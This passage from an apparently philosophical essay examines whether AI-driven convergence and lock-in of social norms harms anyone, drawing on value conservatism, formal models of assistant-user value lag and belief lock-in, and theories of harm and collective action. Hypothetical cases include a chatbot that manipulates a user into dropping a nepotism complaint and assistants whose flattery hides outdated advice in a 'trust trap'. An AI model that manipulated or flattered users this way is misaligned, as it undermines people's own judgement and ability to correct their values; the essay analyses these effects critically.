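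Nebel doubts that Cohen has justified this extra weight. Caring about things for their own sake doesn't obviously rule out replacing one with another. We also don't think we must preserve every valuable thing, such as a sandcastle or a pleasant sensation, for as long as possible. And the view has odd results once a change has happened. Cohen, a fellow of All Souls College, Oxford, wanted to keep the college as it was. If it changed radically but remained valuable in some way, his principle would give people a reason to preserve the new version and none to restore the old one. Similarly, once everyone has adopted the shared mourning custom, Cohen's argument supports keeping that custom rather than bringing back the old ones.

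Consequentialists, who judge actions by how much value they produce, have a different reply. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that they can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting historical significance as part of a thing's value. If a 600-year-old custom is valuable partly because of its age, a new custom that helps mourners slightly more may not be better overall, in which case adopting it isn't convergence on a better norm.

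Cohen's view is also difficult to apply to norms because a norm exists only while people follow it and expect others to. A statue can stand in a museum with little upkeep, but preserving a norm against people's wishes means pressing them to keep following it. Cohen's view might justify writing a custom down or helping those who want to continue it, but it can't easily justify making a widow receive visitors every evening only because the custom is old.

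Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, bases the reason to conserve things on people's attachment to them. People grow attached to the things that make up their lives, including things of no special value, and it hurts to lose them. This makes it easier to tell when convergence harms someone. An old man who has sat with every bereaved family in his street for 50 years, and finds that nobody wants him to any more, has lost something he cared about. That loss harms him even if the new custom is certainly better, although the gain to mourners may well outweigh it. If nobody was attached to the old custom, Quigley's argument gives no reason to keep it. Any reason it does give weakens over time, since children who grow up with the new custom will become attached to that instead.

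### Language and identity

People are often more attached to their language than to any other custom. Sapiens' *Why Are Languages Worth Preserving?* describes Indigenous communities in Canada that are investing heavily in reclaiming their languages after decades of persecution, despite having few resources. In Tyendinaga Mohawk Territory in Ontario, children at a "language nest" hear only Mohawk all day. It would be much cheaper for everyone to use English, so the effort is good evidence that these families value Mohawk for more than exchanging information. Daniel (2025), in *The Cultural Case for Saving Endangered Languages*, similarly argues for resisting too many foreign words because she thinks doing so helps speakers feel at home in their language.

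But The Week's *Why do we fight so hard to preserve endangered languages?* notes that some speakers of endangered languages find them limiting, because they or their children need the language of education, science and business to succeed. Outsiders who want to preserve variety for its own sake would be asking these families to accept those limits.

The identity argument shows a harm when people lose a way of speaking that they wanted to keep. It holds even if the new language is better for every practical purpose, because they didn't want to keep the old one for practical reasons. It doesn't show a harm to people who gladly gave up their old way of speaking, though their grandchildren may miss out on something. People often don't have to choose, since they can use standard English for a job application and Mohawk or a dialect at home. The danger of losing the language they use at home is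 greater if chatbots polish their private messages too.

Writing style can reveal a person's age or background, and a job applicant may be glad of an editor that hides these clues from an employer. Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that losing such clues could reduce surveillance and discrimination, but could also make it harder to notice signs of depression in someone's writing. The same loss of stylistic variety could therefore help some people and harm others.

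### What shared norms are good for

Some norms are useful mainly because everyone follows the same one. Drivers are safer if they all keep to one side of the road, and it hardly matters which. Hospital staff are less likely to make mistakes if "urgent" means the same thing on every ward. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025), which is mostly a warning about standardisation, accepts that too much diversity can make it harder for people to coordinate and communicate. Mourning customs have some of this usefulness too. Someone who moves between regions may cause offence by staying away where people expect a visit. (The judge Patrick Devlin went further, in a dispute with the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, and claimed that a society needs a shared morality to survive.)

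People may still converge more than is good for them. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, model writers who each choose how far to adopt the style of a shared AI, from 0 for keeping their own style to 1 for taking on the AI's. A writer gains from being easy to read (b), loses by not sounding like themselves (c), and also values being different from other writers (θ). If all writers have the same b, c and θ, and b is more than twice θ, then

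conformity each writer chooses = (b − θ) / (b − θ + c)

conformity that is best for the group = (b − 2θ) / (b − 2θ + c)

The second formula subtracts θ twice because each writer's distinctive style also helps the others stand out, a benefit writers ignore when choosing their own level of conformity. If b is 5, c is 2 and θ is 2, each writer chooses a conformity of 0.6. The best level for the group is 0.33, which would make variety about 2.8 times as great. Every writer would be better off if they all conformed less, but none gains by doing so alone. Even a writer who refuses to conform loses when others conform, because there are fewer styles to stand out against.

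This is a harm compared with what the writers could have had together, and it needs no deception or mistake. But it depends entirely on θ. If people don't value being different from one another, θ is zero, the two formulas give the same answer, and convergence is simply useful. Thejaswi and colleagues have no data on how large θ is. It is probably higher for accents, jokes and poems than for moral norms, since few people would want their colleagues to be more tolerant of nepotism for the sake of variety.

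The model also suggests that writers can get much of the help with less convergence. In simulations where each writer's AI adapted fully to that writer's own style, about three times as much variety remained as when every AI adapted to the population as a whole.

### Variety that nobody should miss

There is more variety when some parents hit their children than when none do, but that variety isn't worth keeping. Mill defended experiments in living only in matters that don't primarily concern others. Cohen's principle protects only things that have value, so it doesn't protect cruelty, however we answer Bader's question of whether the same logic gives existing bad things an extra penalty. Such a penalty could have us replace something bad with something slightly worse, just because the first one already exists.

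Customs often mix good and bad. Suppose the region where neighbours visit every evening also forbids widows to leave the house for a year. If the whole custom disappears, widows are free to go out but lose the company. If they are better off overall, the company is a lost benefit, but the loss may have been avoidable, since people could have dropped the confinement and kept the visits.

Some convergence also happens simply because people find good reasons. Nobody wants a few hospitals to abandon handwashing for the sake of diversity. Mill made an exception for mathematics, where he thought all the argument was on one side, and some moral questions may be nearly as clear. When people have weighed the reasons and agreed, calling their agreement a harm would imply that some of them should have stayed wrong for everyone else's benefit.

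Agreement on a reason also leaves more room for variety than agreement on a ritual. If neighbours everywhere ask the family what it wants and listen to the answer, some families will want food, some company and some to be left alone. A study that recorded only the rule would find complete convergence, even though what neighbours did might vary more within a single street than it used to between regions.

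## Checking whether the norm can still be corrected

If neighbours start asking grieving families what would help instead of visiting unasked, and this leaves many families alone, those who notice can go back to visiting. But the problem will continue if nobody notices or nobody listens to those who do. Lock-in occurs when a norm persists in this way because the means of noticing and correcting its faults have weakened.

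Being able to reverse a norm matters most when nobody is sure which norm is best. Suppose a new norm has an 80% chance of being better than the old one by 1 point a year and a 20% chance of being worse by 2 points a year. If people can never go back, the expected gain over 50 years is 50 × (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2) = 20 points. If they would discover a mistake and reverse it after five years, the expected gain is 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 2 × 5 = 38 points. The ability to go back nearly doubles the expected gain, even though the chance of being wrong is the same.

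A norm can last a long time without being locked in. Hardly anyone wants the norm against slavery to be easier to drop, and people who hold it can still hear objections and answer them, as Mill wanted. A norm can also be too easy to change. If one company could overturn it in a month by retraining a chatbot, people would have little protection against a change for the worse.

Some shifts also fade without anyone correcting them. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, had 200 American adults write advice on three real dilemmas and answer a questionnaire about their values after each. For the second dilemma, some participants first talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, instructed to help them think without recommending anything. The others read a fixed list of AI-written considerations. Those who had talked with a chatbot then gave more weight to personal interests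 relative to social ones, by about 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. By the third dilemma, which everyone answered without AI, the difference had almost disappeared. But someone who consults a chatbot before every hard decision might make each one with shifted priorities, even if the shift fades in between.

### A model of people and their assistants

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model what could happen if everyone had a personal AI assistant that learned their values. Each person has a set of values, V. The assistant has a picture of those values, M, based on the person's past. There is also an optimum, E, the values that would serve the person best in current conditions, and it moves as conditions change. All three are positions in a space with many dimensions, but one dimension is enough to see how the model works. At each step,

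new M = M + λ(V − M)

new V = V + α(M − V) + w(E − V) + the pull of friends + small random changes

Here λ is how quickly the assistant updates its picture of the user's values, α is how strongly it pulls the user towards that picture, and w is how quickly the user learns from experience. The assistant pulls users back because it advises them according to the values they used to have.

Suppose E moves at a steady speed v, and leave out friends and random changes. Eventually V and M also move at speed v, each a fixed distance behind. M moves by λ(V − M) per step, so V − M must equal v/λ. V moves by w(E − V) − α(V − M) per step, which must also equal v. Substituting v/λ for V − M gives

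E − V = v(1 + α/λ) / w

This matches the lag that Tomašev and colleagues derive. The table shows the lag when v is 0.001 and w is 0.05. Since E moves by 0.001 per step, a lag of 0.10 means users hold the values that would have suited them 100 steps earlier.

| Assistant | Lag | Steps behind |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 20 |
| Strong pull, fast updating (α = 0.2, λ = 0.5) | 0.028 | 28 |
| Strong pull, slow updating (α = 0.2, λ = 0.05) | 0.10 | 100 |

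Friends don't reduce the average lag if the same values would suit everyone, because the friends are behind too.

Users may not notice the problem. The distance between a user and the assistant's picture of them is v/λ, which doesn't depend on α. With slow updating this distance is 0.02, however far behind the assistant has kept them both. In the model, people stop using an assistant only when it seems to disagree with them, so they keep trusting one that agrees with them but is wrong about the world. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. Flattery makes it worse by hiding even the small mismatch that remains.

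In a simulation of 1,000 users with 60 dimensions of values, a stronger pull from the assistants made users fall further behind and do worse. After a sudden jump in E, recovery took much longer when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1. In one run with an extreme jump, a population with an α of 0.1 recovered quickly, while one with an α of 0.5 stayed far from the optimum and kept using its assistants heavily.

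However, that run ended 120 steps after the jump, and the researchers prove that the basic model always settles down. If E stops moving, everyone eventually catches up. With the numbers in the table's last row, a user would take about 62 steps to close half the distance after a jump, compared with about 14 without AI. The delay is serious, but people can still correct their values.

The delay could reinforce itself if institutions follow public opinion. Tomašev and colleagues let E depend partly on what people currently value, as it would if employers rewarded whatever most people approved of. Suppose E moves towards average opinion as fast as people learn from E. Without AI, society then changes at half the speed that outside conditions would otherwise produce, and with the slow-updating assistants it changes at a sixth of that speed.

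### Why the optimum carries the verdict

Lock-in looks bad here only because the researchers stipulate that E is where people ought to be. They define E by what brings people the most utility in current conditions, which may not be what is right. Under a government that rewards informers, the values that bring the most utility might include a willingness to report one's neighbours. An assistant that kept people 100 steps behind would be protecting them. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this, giving the erosion of human rights protections as an example of change that people might do well to resist.

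Their remedy has the same difficulty. They suggest that an assistant should pull less, and update faster, when its user is far from E. In a simulation, this frees people quickly after a shock. But a real assistant would need to estimate E, and a developer that could measure the best values directly would hardly need to worry about lock-in. The researchers accept that designers would have to use indirect signals instead.

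Faster updating alone doesn't require anyone to know E, which is a reason to prefer it when nobody knows where the best norm lies. But it lets users move more freely in whatever direction their experience takes them, good or bad, so it doesn't stop a society from learning the wrong lessons.

### When new facts stop counting

In the basic model, people never become less able to learn, because w stays the same. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how they could lose that ability. In its model, people estimate an unknown quantity from their own imperfect measurements. An AI combines everyone's current beliefs and reports the result. Each person treats the report as independent evidence, although it includes their own earlier opinion. They therefore count that opinion twice and become more confident, and the AI includes this inflated confidence in its next report.

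The group fails to reach the truth if

number of users × weight the AI gives each user × weight each user gives the AI > 1

A weight of 0.1 means treating someone's belief as a tenth as precise as they say it is. With 100 users and weights of 0.09 in both directions, the number of users times the two weights is 0.81, and the group finds the right answer. With weights of 0.11, the product is 1.21, and the group settles on a wrong answer. Above the threshold, confidence compounds each round while new measurements add only a steady amount of information, so eventually a new fact barely changes what anyone believes.

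The proof shows that the final belief is wrong, though possibly only slightly. It also assumes that people never allow for the loop. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, so a large number of users doesn't guarantee lock-in. They also note that fact-checking works against lock-in.

They then simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, each starting from an opinion posted on a Reddit debating forum. In each round, every copy consulted an "authority" that had learned its opinion from the group. On all four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations, the group converged near one end of the range of views, typically at about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the researchers never showed the copies any new evidence, so the simulation doesn't show whether the group would have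 resisted correction. Copies of one language model may also agree more readily than people would.

The team also analysed 837,989 conversations between real users and ChatGPT, collected by a website that offered access to it, and measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in what users wrote. Over the year, variety fell among people talking to GPT-4 but rose among those talking to GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend also turned downwards at each of three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. That would fit a loop in which new versions learn from users and then influence them.

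When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six of their measures pointed towards less variety after a switch, but only two were statistically significant. They call their evidence early-stage and aren't certain why the drops occur. The topics people raise with a chatbot are also an imperfect guide to their beliefs. For example, someone might stop discussing religion with a new version because it answers other questions better.

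### Training AI on past moral change

In an earlier project, *ProgressGym* (2024), Qiu, Zhang and colleagues tried to build AI systems that would keep up with moral change. They gathered 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022. They trained 18 language models, two on each century's writing, to stand in for the people of the time, and used each model's answers to thousands of moral questions to describe its values.

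The researchers set three tests for methods of training an AI. The AI had to follow values as they changed from century to century, predict later values from earlier ones, and influence simulated people without holding them back. The third test comes closest to testing for lock-in, because the researchers trained each century's simulated people on the AI's output and then compared their values with those of later centuries.

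Some methods aligned the AI with the latest century. Others extended past trends, either in a straight line or along a curve. The straight-line method consistently did worse than at least one of the others. This is a small reason not to assume that morals will keep moving in their recent direction, but the differences were often slight and the researchers describe the results as exploratory. Nearly all the texts were in English, and the historical models reflected past trends in values only weakly.

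The second and third tests also score values better the closer they are to those of later centuries. In effect, this treats later values as better, despite the project's stated neutrality about the direction of progress. This is the circularity that Prinz complained of. The Atlantic slave trade grew enormously between 1500 and 1750, so someone who had built the same tests in 1750 might have rewarded an AI for anticipating attitudes that made the trade acceptable.

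### The wrong of blocking change

Ammann argues in *The Value Change Problem* that AI can do wrong both by causing illegitimate changes in people's values and by preventing legitimate ones. By legitimate changes she means, roughly, those that people determine for themselves.

Her argument starts with a society that arbitrarily stops people from taking up pursuits that might change what they care about. Most of us would call it authoritarian even if everyone in it were content. It subjects people to arbitrary power and denies them a part in shaping their own lives. Anyone who wants to be free to change their mind also has reason to protect that freedom for others, especially if they don't know what position in society they will have. And since people have often been wrong about what is valuable, they should leave themselves room to learn what is.

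Ammann's argument doesn't require anyone's values to change, only that nobody arbitrarily closes off the possibility. One could object that people don't want their deepest values to change, as a mother doesn't want room to stop loving her children. But people are often mistaken about which of their values are the deep ones. A man might think obedience to his father is one of them until he has met people who live differently.

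It is less clear that an assistant wrongs anyone by being slow to update its picture of its user. No one has forbidden the user anything, and many people ask for advice that suits their existing tastes. The case that it does wrong the user is stronger when the user can't easily get advice elsewhere, or when a developer knows about the effect and keeps it because predictable customers are profitable.

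Ammann adapts her main mechanism from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's *Value Collapse*. Nguyen argues that values direct attention, so a very explicit value firmly limits what people are willing to investigate and makes the question of what matters look settled. Suppose a firm replaces its vague commitment to fair promotion with a single measure, the share of promotions that go to managers' relatives. If the share falls to zero, people who look only at the measure will see a complete success, even if managers now promote their golf partners instead.

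AI can strengthen this effect because it pursues a stated measure more thoroughly and in more places. Ammann's example is software that screens job applications. A person reading applications who keeps seeing an unexpected kind of talent may realise the firm's criteria are too narrow. Software that ranks applicants by those criteria will filter the same people out, so nobody at the firm will learn what the firm is missing.

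*Value Capture* (Nguyen 2024) discusses research on American law schools. Before *US News and World Report* ranked the schools, applicants had to think about whether they wanted, for example, a school for corporate lawyers or one that served poor communities. Once the rankings appeared, most applicants aimed for the highest-ranked school they could get into. Schools with unusual missions lost donations and applicants, and most gave up those missions. This made the rankings harder to question, because fewer schools were left to show what the rankings left out.

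Explicit measures don't always have this effect. Nguyen distinguishes being captured by a measure from using it as a stand-in and regularly checking it against what one cares about. Someone can count their daily steps for a few months, ask whether they feel healthier, and stop if they don't. An explicit standard can even make correction easier. A rejected applicant can challenge a published hiring rule, but has much less to go on if the firm says only that she wasn't the right fit. So whether anyone ever checks a standard against its purpose matters more than whether the firm writes it down.

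### Good behaviour that wears away its own support

Even an AI that improves behaviour could make a good norm harder to keep. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) analyses a game in which two strangers each choose whether to cooperate. In the paper's numerical example, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that person gets 0 and the other gets 5. Selfish people care only about these payoffs. Conditional cooperators also value mutual cooperation for its own sake, but will cooperate only if they think the other person is likely enough to do the same.

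In the model, cooperation without AI is possible only if at least half the population are conditional cooperators. If only 40% are, everyone expects others not to cooperate, so nobody does and everyone gets a payoff of 1. The outcome changes when people can let an AI agent act for them and one kind, the "moral AI", can only cooperate and is known to be limited in this way. In equilibrium, 70% of the conditional cooperators adopt it. Other conditional cooperators cooperate when they meet it, and selfish people exploit it. The average payoff rises to about 1.3 for conditional cooperators and about 2.1 for selfish people.

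Everyone is better off than before, but selfish people gain most. Ao and Wu assume that preferences spread when they bring higher payoffs, so the share of conditional cooperators falls. Once it reaches one sixth, moral AI is no longer worth using. Everyone's payoff returns to 1, but fewer people now want to cooperate, and nothing in the model reverses that decline. The makeup of the population has changed, although no individual has become more selfish.

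The result changes if people can refuse to deal with each other. In one equilibrium, both types use moral AI and turn away anyone who doesn't. Everyone then earns 3, so selfish people lose their advantage. This stops the decline but doesn't reverse it, because conditional cooperators don't earn more than selfish people in any equilibrium. In other equilibria, selfish people still earn more, and the model doesn't determine which equilibrium a society would reach.

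The model leaves out reputation, punishment and repeated dealings, which all help to sustain cooperation among real people. It also assumes that preferences follow material success, which may be a poor description of how children acquire a conscience. Its most useful lesson is that cooperation can rise in the early years while the number of people prepared to uphold the norm falls. A researcher who looked only at behaviour in those years would wrongly conclude that the norm was secure.

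### Signs to watch

Researchers can check whether a norm is becoming harder to correct without first deciding which norm is best. One sign is a loss of dissent. Qiu and colleagues treat a falling variety of views as an early indicator of lock-in, but variety also falls when people agree for good reasons. Comparing what people say in public with what they say in anonymous surveys would be more informative. If private doubts about a norm grow and public criticism doesn't, objections aren't reaching the people who could act on them. Researchers could also follow individual objections to see whether anyone answers them, and whether chatbots present them fairly to users who ask.

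How quickly people respond to new facts is harder to measure, because someone has to decide which facts ought to change a norm. Researchers could avoid making that decision themselves by asking the norm's supporters in advance what would change their minds. Suppose most people who favour asking the family say they would reconsider if it left many mourners alone. If good studies then find that it does, researchers can record how long people and chatbots take to change their advice. If heavy users of chatbots responded more slowly than otherwise similar people who rarely use them, that would be evidence of the kind of lag that Tomašev and colleagues describe, and it wouldn't depend on the researchers' own view of mourning. Some supporters may have good reasons to doubt the studies, so it would be worth asking those who don't change their advice why not.

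Dependence on a few sources can be dangerous even when everyone seems well informed. In an extension of their model, Tomašev and colleagues let the assistant supply part of what its user learns about the world, biased by its outdated picture of the user. With the slow-updating assistant from the table, the lag rises from 0.10 to 0.22 if half of what users learn comes this way, and to 1.18 if nine tenths does. It grows without limit as the share approaches 100%. They also find that if a tenth of the population is stuck, everyone else is harmed much more when that tenth includes the people whom most others listen to.

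A survey could ask people where they last heard that a custom they follow was causing harm. For a mourning custom, mourners, doctors and local newspapers would be fairly independent sources. If most people named the same two or three chatbots, it would be worth checking whether those chatbots report harm from customs they recommend.

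## Identifying who, if anyone, is harmed

Suppose years of advice from chatbots have made a country lenient about nepotism. Mei drops her complaint about the manager's cousin. An outside applicant misses the job that the cousin got. Nobody wants to eat lunch with an older colleague who still calls such promotions corrupt. Each of them may have a different grievance, and some people who dislike the change may have lost nothing.

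Most writers on AI who define harm borrow from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who describes it as a setback to an interest. People have an interest in anything whose condition makes them better or worse off, such as their health, their income or a tolerable social environment. Feinberg was writing about criminal law, and for that purpose he counted only setbacks that also wrong someone, which means treating them unjustly. To identify a "wrongful setback to an interest", we therefore have to ask both whether someone lost something they had a stake in and whether anyone treated them unjustly in bringing that about.

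Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark (2024), in *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs*, recommend asking separately whether someone was harmed and whether they were wronged, because the answers can differ. If software justifiably selects an employee for redundancy, it harms her, but nobody has wronged her. In their contrasting example, company A's hiring software rejects a qualified job seeker because he belongs to a protected group, but he gladly takes a job at company B and would have turned A down anyway. Company A wronged him but may not have harmed him.

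Feinberg also recognised "hurts" and "offences", which are unpleasant but don't impede any interest. Someone who winces whenever a friend writes "I hear your concern" suffers a hurt. The hurt would become a harm if she stopped confiding in her friends because their replies all sounded like a machine's, since she has a stake in those friendships.

### Users, holdouts and third parties

It is unclear which of Mei's interests, if any, was set back. Her complaint might have won fairer promotions, or it might have earned her a reputation as a troublemaker, in which case she was better off not making it. The chatbot's manipulation wronged her either way. To show that it also harmed her, a critic could point to her interest in making up her own mind. People plausibly have that interest, but if the critic relies on a general interest in never being wronged, every wrong becomes a harm by definition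 and the distinction is useless. It would be more convincing to show that Mei lost something further, such as a pay rise or confidence in her own judgement.

The colleague who eats alone has lost company and standing. A dialect speaker whose letters now look careless beside chatbot-written ones may lose more, because her livelihood is at stake. Whether anyone wronged her depends on the job. A recruiter who rejects her for warehouse work because of her grammar treats her unjustly, but a newspaper hiring a sub-editor may be entitled to ask for standard English.

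People who lose from a better norm can also suffer real setbacks. If a country that tolerated nepotism became strict about it, a manager's cousin would lose a promotion he had counted on, though he had no right to it. Law and Religion Forum's *On Mill's Influence on Constitutional Law* (2021) complains that the winners of cultural conflicts feel justified in dismissing the losers' further losses as "not harms". This is easy to do if we count only wrongful setbacks, because the cousin's loss is left out once we decide that he had no right to the promotion. If we ask separately whether he lost something and whether the loss wronged him, we can acknowledge his loss and still tell him that nobody owes him compensation for it.

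For outsiders, the new norm affects both their chances of a job and their claim to fair consideration. Suppose 20 outsiders apply for a post that the manager has already promised to his cousin. Only one of them would otherwise have got it, and usually nobody can say which. One person has therefore lost a job, but the manager has wronged all 20, because he owed each of them a fair hearing. (They all wasted an afternoon on the application too.)

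An outsider might not be able to prove that a norm of hiring relatives has harmed her, even over a whole career. Suppose she has a 5% chance at each job she applies for, and relatives then start taking one job in ten. Her chance falls to 4.5%, so after 30 applications she can expect 1.35 offers instead of 1.5, and she will never know which rejection, if any, was due to the new norm. But among 1,000 jobs, 100 now go to relatives who would not otherwise have got them, so we can be confident that some outsiders, about 100, have lost work, even though we can't identify them.

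### People raised under the new norm

Ana grows up in the lenient country and cannot find the work she trained for, because she has no well-placed relatives. Her life is still well worth living. She was born in 2045, about twenty years after chatbots came into wide use, which makes it surprisingly hard to say that their spread harmed her.

The difficulty is the non-identity problem. A child conceived even a month later would have come from a different egg and sperm, and so would have been a different person. Anything that changes when couples meet or conceive therefore changes who comes to exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* quotes Derek Parfit asking how many of us could claim that we would have been born "even if railways and motor cars had never been invented". Chatbots can have the same effect, because they help people write to dates and decide whether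 to move for a job. Without them, Ana's parents would probably not have conceived a child at the same moment, if they had met at all. Ana would then not have existed, so she is not worse off than she would have been.

Parfit's example is a community that uses up its natural resources. People live slightly better for two centuries, and then the quality of life falls sharply. Those who suffer would never have existed if the community had conserved its resources, because different policies lead to different marriages and births. If an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone, the community seems to have done nothing wrong, which most philosophers find impossible to believe.

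The non-identity problem applies to only some of the harms from a norm change. A manager who turns Ana down in 2070 in favour of his nephew makes her worse off, because by then she exists whatever he decides. So does a government that could have restored fair hiring in 2065 and chose not to. The problem also doesn't arise for children who were already alive when the norm changed. Ana seems to lose only her complaint against the people who started the shift before her parents conceived her.

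Philosophers have tried to show that she can still make that complaint. Elizabeth Harman argues that an act can harm someone by putting them in a bad state, such as pain or disease, even if it does not leave them worse off. Seana Shiffrin imagines a gold bar that falls from the sky as a gift and hits you on the head. She thinks it harms you even though you end up richer. But it is hard to say which states count as harms, and being passed over for jobs is a much less obvious example than pain.

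Another proposal compares people by description. On this view, the job applicants of 2070 can be worse off than the job applicants of 2070 would have been under the old norm, even if the two groups share no members. Surveys often compare generations this way. Parfit objected that no familiar moral principle lets us conclude from such a comparison that the actual applicants were wronged. A report that "young people are worse off because of AI" may be accurate in this sense even if AI has made no individual young person worse off.

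James Woodward appeals to rights instead. In his example, an airline refuses to sell Smith a ticket because of his race, and the plane crashes, killing everyone on board. The refusal saved Smith's life but still violated his right not to suffer discrimination. Ana might likewise have a right to a fair chance at work, which the people who eroded the norm disregarded. Parfit replied that people who don't regret a choice they owe their lives to may in effect have waived the right. I think this reply is weaker for Ana than for Parfit's cases, because the managers who turn her down violate her right again each time, and she can be glad she exists without waiving her claim against them.

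Some philosophers try to solve the problem with T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if one could not justify it to others by principles they could not reasonably reject. Katz doubts that this works, arguing that one would have to justify the choice to the actual person who results from it, whose actual reasons include the fact that she exists only because of that choice.

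People who would have existed anyway raise a different difficulty. Ben was two when the norm changed. He grew up believing that decent people find work for their relatives, and he would be ashamed to hire a stranger over his sister. Ana may hate the norm even though she is glad to be alive, but Ben approves of it.

Ben's approval of the norm is weak evidence in its favour, because the norm shaped his values. We can still ask whether he has lost anything that matters to him. If he is unemployed because he has no well-connected relatives, he has lost income, which matters to him whatever he thinks of nepotism. But suppose he has a good job, and his only "loss" is that he doesn't care about fairness to strangers the way his grandparents did. A critic could say that this harms him because he has an interest in holding correct moral beliefs. The critic would first have to show that his grandparents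 were right, so this supposed harm can't be a reason for thinking that the new norm is worse.

### When no single conversation makes a difference

A chatbot's defender might say that no single conversation has ever changed a country's morals. In Parfit's case of the Harmless Torturers, a thousand people each turn a dial by one notch. As Nefsky describes it in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, no current runs through the victim at the lowest setting and he is in agony at the highest, but he can't feel the difference between any two neighbouring settings. Each torturer can similarly say that the victim would have been in just as much pain without his turn.

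Nobody concludes from this case that the victim is fine. So a million conversations can do serious harm even if no single one makes a noticeable difference. But the case does make it difficult to blame any one contributor.

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, argues that individual acts in such cases usually do matter, because somewhere there is a threshold. His main example is a butcher who orders another 25 chickens each time he sells 25. Most purchases make no difference. But a shopper who doesn't know how many chickens people will buy that day has a 1 in 25 chance of completing a batch, and if she does, 25 more chickens suffer. The expected effect of buying one chicken is therefore

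1/25 × 25 chickens = 1 chicken

Something similar could happen with norms. Suppose a labour ministry restarts its count of complaints about unfair hiring each year and opens one inquiry for every 25, and each inquiry wins a fair hearing for 50 applicants. A chatbot that talks one person out of complaining has a 1 in 25 chance of preventing an inquiry, so the expected harm is 50/25, or two applicants denied a fair hearing. The calculation fails if people know how close the total is to the next threshold. Kagan admits that a shopper who somehow knew that the day's total would be 67 with her purchase and 66 without it could buy the chicken without adding to the suffering. Likewise, if only three people a year ever complained to the ministry, the count would never reach 25, and talking one of them out of it would not prevent an inquiry.

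The torturers seem harder, because no single turn of the dial is supposed to feel any different to the victim. Kagan argues that such a case is impossible. At setting 0, the victim would say he is not in pain. If each setting felt exactly like the one before, he would have to say the same at setting 1,000. But he is plainly in agony there and would say so, so at least one turn must make a difference he can feel. Each torturer therefore risks making that turn.

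The philosopher Julia Nefsky replied that some harms build up without any trigger. When villagers overfish a lake, there may be no exact number of fish below which the stock can't recover, because "able to recover" has no sharp boundary. The same could be true of pain. A victim who feels an odd tingle might deny being in pain at one setting and report pain at the next, although the two feel alike, because it is unclear whether a tingle counts as pain. Vance (2025) applies her point to the torturers and concludes that no single torturer causes any harm, and that there is no fact about exactly when the victim's pain increases.

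Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, agrees that Nefsky found serious flaws in Kagan's argument but thinks Kagan's conclusion may still hold. Gunnemyr argues that, on the leading theories of vagueness, all such cases have a threshold. According to one of these theories, for example, even a word like "heap" has an exact boundary that nobody can know.

Norms seem more like the lake than the butcher's shop, because there is probably no exact number of shrugs at which colleagues stop having a norm against nepotism. Even if there is one, crossing it might not matter much, because an applicant is hardly worse off when one more shrug turns "a very weak norm" into "no norm". The triggers that matter are more likely to be in institutions, such as the ministry that counts complaints.

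Parfit also suggested that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. Nefsky asks why an act that makes no difference should belong to the set. Christopher Kutz answers that people share responsibility when they intend to do their part in a joint project. But a torturer might turn the dial only because someone offered him fifty dollars and assured him it would make no difference, in which case torture is not his project. Chatbot users have even less of a joint project, since each only wants help with an email.

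Nefsky (2023) argues in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* that an act can help bring about an outcome without by itself making the difference. She again uses an example from Parfit, in which ten thousand people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart for ten thousand thirsty men. A single pint gives each man only a drop more, but it may still be progress towards relieving their thirst. If she is right, a colleague who shrugs at a promotion may be helping to weaken the norm, even though it would have weakened just as much without him.

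The developer's position is much simpler, because a company that decides how its chatbot will talk about nepotism decides it for every conversation at once, as if one person turned the dial through all thousand notches. The company therefore can't claim that its contribution is too small to notice. A better excuse would be that a rival's chatbot would have had the same effect, which raises the problem of preemption again.

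### Can a community be the victim?

Someone might say that the chatbots harmed the country, without identifying any individuals who were harmed. The English judge Patrick Devlin gave this idea its best-known defence in the late 1950s, after a government committee had recommended legalising private homosexual acts between men. According to Murphy's *Legal Moralism and Liberalism*, Devlin held that shared moral beliefs bind a society together, whether or not they are true or reasonable. He argued that people who flout the shared morality tend to undermine society even if they have no direct victims, so the law may stop them just as it may stop treason.

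H. L. A. Hart, Devlin's leading opponent, thought Devlin had no evidence for his claim and compared it to the emperor Justinian's belief that homosexuality caused earthquakes. Murphy finds this a little harsh. He thinks some claims of this kind deserve consideration, such as the claim that greater tolerance of divorce and adultery in the 1960s led men to abandon their families, but that they need evidence like any other causal claim.

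Hart also had a deeper objection. He accepted that a society needs some shared morality, such as rules against violence, but Devlin seemed to slide from there to the idea that a society is identical with the morality it has at a given moment. On that view, any change in morality destroys one society and creates another. Britain would then have ceased to exist several times since 1800, whereas we would normally say that it was the same society with a changed morality.

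Devlin answered that he had claimed only that departures from shared morality, like subversive acts, can threaten society, not that every one does. This is more believable, but someone then has to show that a particular change is dangerous. Feinberg (1987), in *Some Unswept Debris from the Hart-Devlin Debate*, expects most modern readers to abandon Devlin's claim that society would disintegrate, and criticises him for leaving so little room for natural moral change.

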